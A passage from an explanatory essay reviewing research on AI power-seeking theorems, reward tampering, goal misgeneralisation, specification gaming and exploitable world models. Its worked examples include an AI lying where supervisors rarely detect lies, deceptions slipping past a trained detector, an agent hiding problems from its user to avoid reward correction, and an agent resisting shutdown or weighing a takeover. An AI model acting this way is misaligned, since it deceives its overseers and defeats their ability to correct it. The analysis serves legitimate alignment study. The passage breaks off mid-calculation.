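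He then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has randomly chosen desires, and asks what it would do. His answer is that, in any single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the junction result, where the agent is more likely to go right only because it can choose again when it gets there. Suppose a coin toss decided between B and C instead. Going right would then be worth the average of two random rewards, which is as likely to be below A's reward as above it, provided the distribution is symmetric around its mean. The probability of going right would therefore fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

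Gallow finds that an agent with three or more options is biased toward those that leave less to chance. If the values of different outcomes have standard deviation σ, the value of a guaranteed outcome also has standard deviation σ, but the value of a coin toss between two outcomes has a standard deviation of only σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. Averaging makes extreme values rarer, so the coin toss is less often the best or worst option. The bias can be mild. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

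This bias does not clearly favour power. Gallow notes that an agent that made itself more intelligent would find its own later choices harder to predict, and that a very disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its life than by preserving it. He also finds a bias toward preserving one's desires and a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. The first is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The second is the junction effect again, but it conflicts with the preference for certainty. In an online comment, Gallow explained that plans that keep options open are favoured because they are more numerous and disfavoured because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

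Gallow also lets the agent care about its own acts as well as their outcomes. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to seize resources, even if the resources would help. An agent whose rewards depend only on the final outcome can't have this preference.

His conclusion applies to an agent whose desires we know nothing about. We would know more about a brain-like agent, because programmers would have written its reward function. This could make the case for power-seeking stronger or weaker. If the robot receives reward only for moving boxes, we can see that it would lose reward by being shut down, without having to count reward functions.

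### What do most goals tell us about one agent?

David Thorstad, another philosopher, first set out five objections in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a later paper of his, concentrates on three.

One objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't tell us what the agent will do. Suppose going left leads to A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. An agent that values A at 5, B at 2 and C at 1 goes left. Most rearrangements of those numbers would send it right, but it acts on the values it has. The number of rearrangements that favour going right matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those other values. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. He could have harmed her in many ways, including blackmail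 and murder, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he helps her.

This is convincing for people. For machines, the result about trained agents gives a partial reply, since it identifies values that training would fail to distinguish. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to avoid disastrous values even if its training is far from perfect. As evidence that current systems understand morality, he cites the language model GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. But GPT-4o learned from human writing, and a brain-like agent might understand morality equally well as part of its world model and still give it no weight in its value function.

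Thorstad also argues that if the theorems were a reliable guide, the threat would be easy to remove. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains far more options than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the junction example, dividing A into ten such states lowers the probability of going right from 2/3 to 2/12, or about 17%.

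Defenders of the theorems could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy solution. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but he thinks it gives up the method of counting states. If a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

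The second reply seems right, and it suggests a better argument for shutdown avoidance than the count. An agent avoids shutdown if the things it values happen mostly while it is running. This is likely for an agent that earns its rewards by working, though it depends on what those rewards are for. The argument would not apply to an agent that mainly wanted a job finished, no matter by whom, and expected its replacement to do the job better.

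### When can we rank options by power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's claim without relying on discounted rewards. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, a contested assumption about real agents, but he lets the agent have any goals as long as it is not indifferent between all outcomes.

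If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the possibilities of the second in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to having this effect, since they help with almost anything. Survival also offers everything death does and more, if we suppose a living agent could always produce the results of its death by doing nothing.

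These conditions are strict, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions. With four possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
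- In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The two agents do better in different positions, so we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which position gives it more useful power.

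The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent with a real chance of such power than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet life.

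He leaves aside agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, though he suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider a liking for it equally probable. Such a dislike can make a large difference. Suppose the outcomes behind the junction and to the left are each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 in total, and the agent loses a fixed amount c if it goes right. The probability that it goes right is then

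2/3 − c + c³/3

This is about 47% when c is 0.2 and about 21% when c is 0.5, so a moderate dislike is enough to reverse the tendency. The theorems don't establish whether a brain-like agent would have such a dislike or whether it would last, since both depend on the agent's motives.

### Keeping options open and taking control from people

There are no people in the junction example, so the agent gains its extra option at nobody's expense. Tarsney gives an example in which everyone has absolute power at once: a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal to future work.

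Turner and colleagues conjecture, by extrapolation, that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when or why this would happen. Taking control away from people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad cites from Gallow.

Shutdown is the clearest case of conflict, because an agent that blocks its off switch to keep its own options open takes an option away from its operators. But a robot that refuses to turn off has not disempowered humanity, so Thorstad distinguishes between pursuing power and pursuing enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which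 seek power without always trying to destroy their competitors, perhaps because they place some value on the people in those other countries.

How far an agent would go depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it expects a value of 0.7 from cooperating with people, 1 from a successful takeover, and 0 from a failed one. If p is its chance of success, it prefers the takeover when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > 0.7

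so it would want a better than 70% chance. If cooperation were worth 0.95, it would want more than 95%. Now suppose the agent also cares about the people it would overpower, so that success is worth 0.5 less to it. A takeover is then worth at most 0.5, and the agent cooperates even if it is certain that it would win. A ruthless agent makes no such deduction. Byrnes's thesis is that a brain-like agent would by default make none either, and proofs that average over every possible goal can neither confirm nor refute that.

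## What would such an agent come to want from the rewards it is given?

A brain-like agent would get its values from reward. A reward function doesn't put a goal into the agent, so the learning algorithm has to infer what to value from the rewards.

Suppose a supervisor presses a button that gives a robot a reward of 1 each time it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot might come to want the reward itself, or the button press that comes just before it. Or it might want rubbish to be in the bin, which is what the supervisor intended and which matched the reward throughout training.

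### How learning divides the credit

A very simple value function shows why the rewards alone do not settle this. Let it give one score, b, to any plan in which the button is pressed, and another, c, to any plan in which rubbish ends up in the bin. A plan that includes both is worth b + c. After each reward, both scores change by α times the error:

error = 1 − (b + c)

If both scores start at 0 and α is 0.25, each rises to 0.25 after one reward, to 0.375 after two, and eventually to about 0.5. The robot now gives a value of 0.5 to leaving the rubbish on the floor and pressing the button itself, although it has never done this.

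If the robot could instead recognise rubbish long before it could recognise the button, c would rise to 1 on its own. By the time the robot noticed the button, the error would be 0, so b would stay at 0 and the robot would see no value in pressing it. The two robots would have received the same rewards for the same behaviour, but they would want different things because they noticed things in a different order.

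This can change if the first robot presses the button itself. It expects 0.5 and gets 1, so b rises to 0.625. If it keeps sometimes cleaning and sometimes only pressing the button, its scores settle at b = 1 and c = 0, the only pair that predicts every reward correctly. The robot has then learned what causes its reward, and it no longer cares about rubbish. The second robot would end up with the same scores if it started pressing the button, but with b at 0 it has no reason to start.

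### Is reward itself the goal?

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will mostly be like the second robot. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce many reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can't have both.

Turner's reason is that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking that the pizza shop was nearby and that it would be fun to see them, so those thoughts become more likely in future. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was already having them. Similarly, if a robot has always thought about rubbish, reward has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish. It may later learn that the button controls its training, but nothing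 has yet made it want to press the button.

He also rejects the argument that because training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people do not mainly try to spread theirs. And if reward always comes with reaching a red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

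Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent explores very thoroughly. If they applied to people, anyone for whom cocaine would be highly rewarding would end up travelling across the world to get it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so no real agent gets the experience the proofs require.

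The opposing case starts from agents that aim at reward by definition. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an idealised agent based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no computer could run. They give it access to a "delusion box", a device that can change what the agent observes, including its reward. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it would expect without using one. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its own reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most

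P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 71% confidence that the box exists if ordinary work earns 0.6, and about 91% if it earns 0.9.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others that seek, respectively, a set goal, correct predictions, and new knowledge. They conclude that only the knowledge seeker would leave the box alone, because false observations would teach it nothing about the world. They also consider a simplified case in which the environment can alter the agent's code. The reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, since it needs to stay intact to keep the box set to 1. They present most of these results as arguments, not as rigorous proofs.

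Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on. A large reward could mean that something in the world pleased the people in charge, or that the sending of the reward was itself what mattered. They argue that no observation can refute the second explanation. If a cleaning robot rewires the button that sends its reward and leaves the floor dirty, the reward still arrives, as the second explanation predicts. An agent that accepts this explanation has a reason to take control of how its rewards are produced.

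Cohen and Hutter went further in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, writing that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. The agent would want to keep its reward safe, and it could always do a little more to protect the equipment, using energy that people also need. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* notes that the conclusion depends on two assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid them.

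Turner asks what training would build into an agent that starts with no goal, while Ring and Orseau give their agent the goal of reward from the start. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen successful actions directly and do not plan with a world model. That excludes brain-like agents, but he said in the original essay that he had also considered some model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over.

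Others think even this is too generous to Turner's view. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Model-free methods can also train a network that learns to plan internally, so we cannot infer the type of agent from the type of training.

### Wanting a reward before receiving it

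Once a planner's world model includes the button's wiring, it can predict, without pressing the button, that pressing it would produce a reward. Whether the planner then wants to press it depends on how it scores that prediction.

A planner that adds up the rewards it predicts will find the button attractive as soon as it understands what the button does, even if it has never pressed it. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because the planner doesn't need a past reward to strengthen the thought of pressing it.

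Another kind of planner scores the predicted situation with its learned value function. The robot with c at 1 and b at 0 gives a score of zero to a future in which it presses the button all day and the floor stays dirty. It can also predict that pressing the button would change its scores and make it stop caring about rubbish, which gives it a reason to stay away. Byrnes gives a human example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He foresaw that smoking would be rewarding, and has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

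In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that an actor-critic agent generally judges elaborate plans in the second way, by its value function. But the two kinds of planner are not fully separate. A brain-like agent's value function scores every kind of thought, which could include the thought that something will be rewarding. If that thought has usually come before a reward, it will get a high score too. People seem to work a little like this, since a traveller may want to try a dish after hearing that it is delicious. Turner himself thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He concludes that people care somewhat about reward, but not mainly about it.

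The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes why it is hard to say what reward corresponds to in people. Reward should be simple enough to be an innate training signal but also something people try to achieve, and it is not obvious that one thing can be both.

Programmers can also choose how the planner scores its predictions. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a principle called current-RF optimisation, in which an agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function to give 100 for doing nothing. Its current function gives 0 to a future in which it sits idle and the floors stay dirty, so it has no reason to choose the rewrite. This removes the incentive to change the function, but the robot might still feed the function false information, for example by covering its camera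 with a picture of a clean floor.

Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes solving that problem by defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its observations. The robot would then know that the floor behind the picture was still dirty. Hibbard admits that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. Byrnes makes a similar point in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. He says he would not respond to a villain's threat to blow up the moon by trying to convince himself that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that idea by his current values. A reader replied that people fail to judge such ideas this way all the time.

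A brain-like agent could plausibly end up wanting its reward, but it doesn't have to. Turner's side has the stronger general argument, because training an agent with reward doesn't establish that it wants reward. Byrnes's thesis could still be true, since a robot that only wants clean floors might lock its owners out of the house to keep the floors clean. Wanting reward also isn't always the worse result. A comment on *Reward Function Design* notes that one proposal for making an AI accept shutdown works only if the AI aims at its reward.

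### When the wrong goal fits the training

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They made this mistake less often as the researchers randomised the coin's position in more of the training levels.

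This is an old result about small agents that did not plan, so we can't infer from it what a brain-like agent would want. It does confirm that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

Byrnes thinks that people who work on language models worry too much about this problem, because they picture an AI that developers train first and then release. A brain-like agent would keep learning after release. If it kept reaching the end of the level without the coin and getting no reward, it would come to value going there less, as with the café with the burnt coffee. It would soon look for something that predicts the reward better.

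Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as building another AI or permanently editing one's own reward function, where a later correction comes too late. The second is that the agent may deliberately avoid the experiences that would correct it, as Byrnes does with cigarettes, which he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. An agent might do this to protect good values from a bad reward function or bad values from a good one. It might also protect its values more directly, by setting the learning rate in its own code to zero.

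Byrnes expects agents to want to protect their values by default, especially if they care about the distant future. He imagines a man campaigning to prevent nuclear war who turns down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because his campaign would then fail. But Byrnes does not think this is inevitable. People are often glad that their values changed as they grew older, and an agent with other desires might also welcome some changes.

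### Should the values keep changing?

A brain-like agent's world model must keep learning for the agent to be useful. Its value function learns separately, so developers could stop or limit changes to it. Byrnes thinks they face a dilemma over whether to do so, which he describes at length in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* and more briefly in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

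If the agent's values keep changing to match its rewards, they will come to match the errors in the reward function too. For example, the early values of the robot that ended up with b = 1 and c = 0 were closer to what the supervisor wanted, and more learning made them worse. Byrnes compares the learning algorithm to a river flowing to the sea, since it will keep searching for a way around the barriers the programmers put up. The problem gets more serious as the agent invents new technology, which creates ways to earn reward that the programmers never considered.

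If the updates stop, the agent's values stay fixed while its understanding of the world keeps changing. Suppose developers train an agent until it gives a high score to people being happy, then freeze that score. At that point, the agent has only known people with bodies. Years later, it works out how to make software that talks and laughs like a particular person. The frozen score will determine whether the agent counts a million copies of that software as a million happy people, but nobody chose the answer, and no new reward will correct it.

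The same difficulty affects Byrnes's earlier plan for a brain-like agent. Developers would find the concept of human flourishing inside the agent, manually give it a very high value, and limit later changes. Byrnes asked how anyone could be sure they had found that concept rather than the concept of someone saying the words "human flourishing". He has become more pessimistic about the plan since he published it in 2023.

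In the later notes, Byrnes says he repeatedly rejected one approach because it let the agent's values change, then rejected the next because it froze them. He now accepts this as a dilemma that people face too. If he has to choose, he mostly favours letting the values change, partly because that is how people already live. He also hopes that an agent with good values would use its foresight to protect the important ones. This depends on the agent having good values by the time it can protect them, and the dilemma is partly about how to give it those values.

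He has also corrected a mistake in his own account. In the 2025 post, he imagined Omega, an all-powerful being, offering him a series of buttons. He would press the first, which would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he could never meet in exchange for sparing 100,000 people HIV. Over the following days the offers get worse, until a button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI in a laboratory might also break a small rule without getting caught, then a slightly bigger one, but it would learn from each success that breaking rules brings rewards.

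Byrnes at first explained part of the difference by saying that some of the learning behind compassion pauses when no other people are present, so offers made then could not weaken it. He came to associate paused learning with niceness in general, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says this association was not useful. Pausing learning by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Someone who fell off a horse as a child and never rode again has a value that stopped changing, but it hasn't made them kinder. His reward protects the aliens because it responds to his belief about whether they are happy, so thinking of their deaths is immediately unpleasant.

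This correction matters to anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by ending its training early. An agent whose values freeze before it learns to cheat may be less dangerous than one that keeps learning, but freezing its values won't make it care about people if it didn't already.

### Do rewards for behaviour teach concealment?

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on the agent's thoughts. Nearly all ordinary reward functions are behaviorist. He argues that a capable agent trained with them learns to avoid getting caught, as in the earlier example of the hidden fault, where the AI lied whenever the chance of discovery was low enough.

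What if the supervisors catch most lies? Suppose, as before, that an honest report is worth 0.80 and a successful lie 0.95, with a penalty of 1 for getting caught. The supervisors understand 90% of the AI's projects well and would discover a lie in half of those cases. The other 10% are in a field they barely understand, where they would discover only 2% of lies. Over all projects, the chance of discovery is

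0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452

An AI that cannot tell the two kinds of project apart learns that a lie is worth about 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and it reports honestly everywhere. If it can tell them apart, it learns that a lie is worth 0.45 in the familiar field and 0.93 in the obscure one. It is then honest in nine projects out of ten and lies in the rest, where the supervisors most need to trust it.

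Frequent detection therefore helps, but the rate that matters is the lowest one in any situation the AI can recognise, not the average. In this example, supervisors would have to keep that rate above 15%, even in fields they do not understand, to ensure that honesty always earns more reward than lying. That may be possible for today's systems, but it gets harder if the AI knows much more than the people who check its work. A planner can also look for situations with low detection rates before it has lied in any of them.

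However, behaviour-based rewards give a capable agent an opportunity to learn concealment without guaranteeing that it will, because it can learn only from lies it tells or considers. If it was honest from early on, its value function may give a low score to lying in general, and it may never try a lie in the obscure field. Byrnes would reply that a very capable agent keeps exploring and improving its predictions, so it will eventually discover the difference. That is likely if its values keep changing, but less likely if it dislikes lying and avoids the experiment.

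Basing the reward partly on the AI's internal states, and not only on its behaviour, could change the situation more. Suppose engineers train a detector to recognise when the AI is planning to deceive someone, and subtract reward whenever it fires. The AI would then lose reward even for a lie that no person would have noticed. This would act like the fixed penalty for lying that made the AI honest in the earlier example.

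But the detector can miss some deceptions, and training would reinforce the ones it misses. Suppose the AI has 1,000 ways of thinking through a deception and the detector recognises 990. Training makes those 990 less common and the other 10 more common, because the other 10 still earn the full reward for a successful lie. After enough training, the detector seldom fires even though the AI still lies. Engineers could avoid this by using the detector only to watch the AI and never to train it, but then the detector would not give the AI any reason to dislike lying.

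They could also keep retraining the detector as the AI's thinking changes, but this would require new, correctly labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get once the AI has become good at hiding it. If they stop retraining, the AI's concepts will gradually move away from those the detector learned to recognise. This is the same dilemma that Byrnes describes for the value function.

Byrnes believes that a safe reward function for a brain-like agent would have to depend on the agent's thoughts, and that human social rewards already do. He doesn't think this would be enough to make the agent safe. Curiosity, for example, also rewards something in the mind, and he expects that adding it would make an agent more dangerous.

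### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun proposed a different solution in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes an agent that plans with a learned world model. The agent tries to minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the sign reversed. Its cost module includes an intrinsic cost that engineers build in and that learning cannot change. It also includes a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost and serves as a value function.

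LeCun argues that such an agent can be safe because people choose its intrinsic cost, which determines what it tries to do. For example, they could give the agent something like empathy by making the cost low when it sees joy in people nearby. The intrinsic cost is fixed, so the agent's basic drives cannot drift as it learns. He has since described such agents as having guardrails, which are costs that rule out dangerous plans whatever the task. A guardrail might stop a household robot from swinging its arm while it holds a knife near someone. The agent would check each plan against its guardrails before acting, so it would not have to learn from an accident.

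This design has some advantages. As in current-RF optimisation, a planner that judges the future by its present costs has no reason to rewrite them. A guardrail on an arm's movement is also easy to write down and test.

Byrnes's general objection in *Foom & Doom 2*, that nobody knows what to write, applies to any more complicated cost function. For example, an agent that wanted only joy in nearby people might drug them, like the planner rewarded for its user's happiness. Making such a cost function permanent would also make the mistake permanent.

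It is also hard to make a fixed cost detect joy. Engineers would have to connect it either to simple signals, such as smiles, which the agent could produce without causing joy, or to a concept in the agent's learned world model, which would change as the agent learned even if the cost did not. Guardrails avoid this problem to the extent that they concern simple physical things, which lying and manipulation are not. LeCun's proposal is therefore more convincing for a household robot than for an agent that runs a company.

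### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton take almost the opposite approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience and to get their rewards from measurable events in the world. The user would guide which measurements count. If she wanted to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. She would tell the agent how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust the combination in response.

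They argue that this makes mistakes correctable. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, people would show concern, and the system could change the reward before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them.

Byrnes replied in a post arguing that their proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem, and he repeats the main points in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The user's feedback has the same weakness as the "approve" button, since the agent can get more reward by forcing her to give good feedback. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent can also get more of it by changing people so that they show more happiness and less distress.

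Correction would work for some of the fitness agent's mistakes but might not for others. If the agent tried to raise its user's step count by sending her on pointless walks at midnight, she would complain, and the system would give more weight to sleep. Many ordinary mistakes can be corrected this way, and for such mistakes Silver and Sutton are right that a reward people can adjust is better than a fixed one.

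A planner might foresee the correction, however. Suppose its current plan earns 1 a week, and it predicts that the user will notice a problem in ten weeks and change the reward. By the standard of its present reward function, what it does after that will be worth only 0.2 a week. Over the following 40 weeks the change would cost it

40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32

If the agent would lose 5 by keeping her from noticing, it has a good reason to do so. Developers could try to remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its reward function would never change, so that it would leave the loss of 32 out of its calculations. But they would also have to keep her feedback out of its reward. If the agent received any reward for her satisfaction, it would still gain by hiding the problem from her, even if it expected no correction.

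## How have existing model-based reinforcement learning agents behaved?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that people who built planning and reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant would confirm, from experience, that such agents are ruthless by default when they work at all. The only evidence he cites for this is a 2020 DeepMind blog post. The post gives good evidence that trained agents exploit badly written rewards, but much less evidence about agents that plan with a learned world model.

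### Loopholes in the reward

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report in *Specification gaming*, the post that Byrnes cites, that they have collected about 60 examples.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent learned to flip the red block upside down on the table, which raised its bottom face as high as stacking would have.

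In Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, the programmers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible. To guide it, they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent drove in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Suppose finishing is worth 100 and each circle is worth 15. Seven circles then earn more than finishing. The programmers could have avoided this by rewarding progress and taking away the same amount for losing it. If Φ(s) measures how far along the course the boat is, then, leaving out discounting, moving from s to s′ would earn

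Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and a boat that circled back to where it started would have earned 0.

Another agent had to grasp an object with a simulated hand. Its reward came from a model trained on the judgments of people who watched its attempts. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so. The agent need not have known that anyone was watching, although its behavior resembles lying. Training strengthened the movements that people approved of, including some that only looked right from the camera's position.

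Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour common, and language models trained with rewards also exploit loopholes. But we can't judge how common these failures are from a collection of them, because it leaves out the agents that did what their programmers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues also don't say whether the arm, the boat or the hand planned with a learned world model. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, certainly planned, and their post gives it as an example of a welcome surprise. Its Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol astonished experts and helped it win, as its programmers wanted.

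The post therefore gives more support to Byrnes's claim about maximising a reward than to his claim about planning. We still have reason to expect planners to find loopholes, because they choose between plans by the same kind of score. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### Planning and practising in imagination

MuZero, Byrnes's comparison for a brain-like agent, plans each time it acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes how it applies Monte Carlo tree search to its learned model. The program simulates a move, predicts what would follow, and explores promising sequences of moves further. It then makes the move with the best predicted long-term results.

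The Dreamer agents, a series developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use a world model for training. The model learns from recorded experience and then generates simulated sequences of events, from which the actor and critic learn. When acting, the agent follows its trained actor without searching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this method to Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained a controller inside a model learned from images, reviving an idea Schmidhuber had published in 1990.

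*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that Dreamer uses to value each step of an imagined sequence:

target(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × V(t+1) + λ × target(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward, V(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined situation, and target(t+1) is the same calculation made one step later. The number λ determines how much weight the rest of the imagined sequence gets compared with the critic's estimate. Suppose an agent in the video game Minecraft imagines entering a cave, which brings no reward and which the critic values at 0.5. It then imagines finding a diamond there, for a reward of 1, and the sequence ends. With λ at 0.95 and γ at 1 for simplicity, entering the cave is worth

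0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.975

This is well above 0.5, so the actor becomes more likely to enter such caves. The calculation would be the same if the real cave were empty.

Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the latest version, Dreamer 4, only on recordings of people playing, 2,541 hours in total. It never practised in the real game. It learned first to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to do better than its imitation by practising in its own model of the game.

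Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that only imitated human players, built on the vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model helped most with the hardest items. These results are some evidence for Byrnes's view that search can go further than imitation, although Dreamer 4 was still far worse than an experienced player.

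### When the world model is wrong

An agent can exploit mistakes in its own world model as well as in its reward. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out tasks inside several models of Minecraft. In one called Oasis, the player would place a few blocks and the model would then add large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent trained there with a reward for building a wall could learn to place a few blocks and stop, which would leave it with only those blocks in the real game. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and only 5 in Oasis, but Dreamer 4's model also made mistakes, such as sometimes changing the items the player was carrying.

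*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies.

Considering more options can make the problem worse. Suppose a planner has a familiar plan that it correctly values at 0.70. It also considers some unfamiliar plans, each actually worth 0.50, but its estimate of each one has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 10 unfamiliar plans, the highest estimate is about 0.65 on average, so the planner usually keeps the familiar plan. With 1,000, the highest estimate is about 0.82 on average, so the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets 0.50 instead of 0.70.

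A model can predict ordinary events very well and still be bad for planning, because the planner picks out the rare cases where the model's predictions are much too optimistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore evaluates a model's errors by their effect on planning, not by how well the model fits the data.

Errors also build up over long plans. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98 and mistakes are independent, it gets an entire 10-step plan right 82% of the time, but an entire 100-step plan only 13% of the time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a planning distance within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. An agent that ran a company for years would need a very accurate model or frequent corrections from the real world.

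### Would the usual remedies also prevent extreme plans?

One reader of Byrnes's post hoped that the remedies for these errors might also make seizing power less attractive to a planner. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score = predicted value − k × uncertainty

With k = 2, the best of the 1,000 unfamiliar plans scores 0.82 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.62, and the planner keeps its familiar plan. The penalty would also lower the score of a takeover plan if its success depended on many guesses about how people would react.

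But the penalty is for not knowing what will happen, and a harmful plan can be very predictable. In the earlier example of an AI rewarded for its user's happiness, helping her with her work scored 0.70 and drugging her scored 0.99. Suppose the AI's uncertainty is 0.10 about the help and only 0.02 about the drug:

helping: 0.70 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.50

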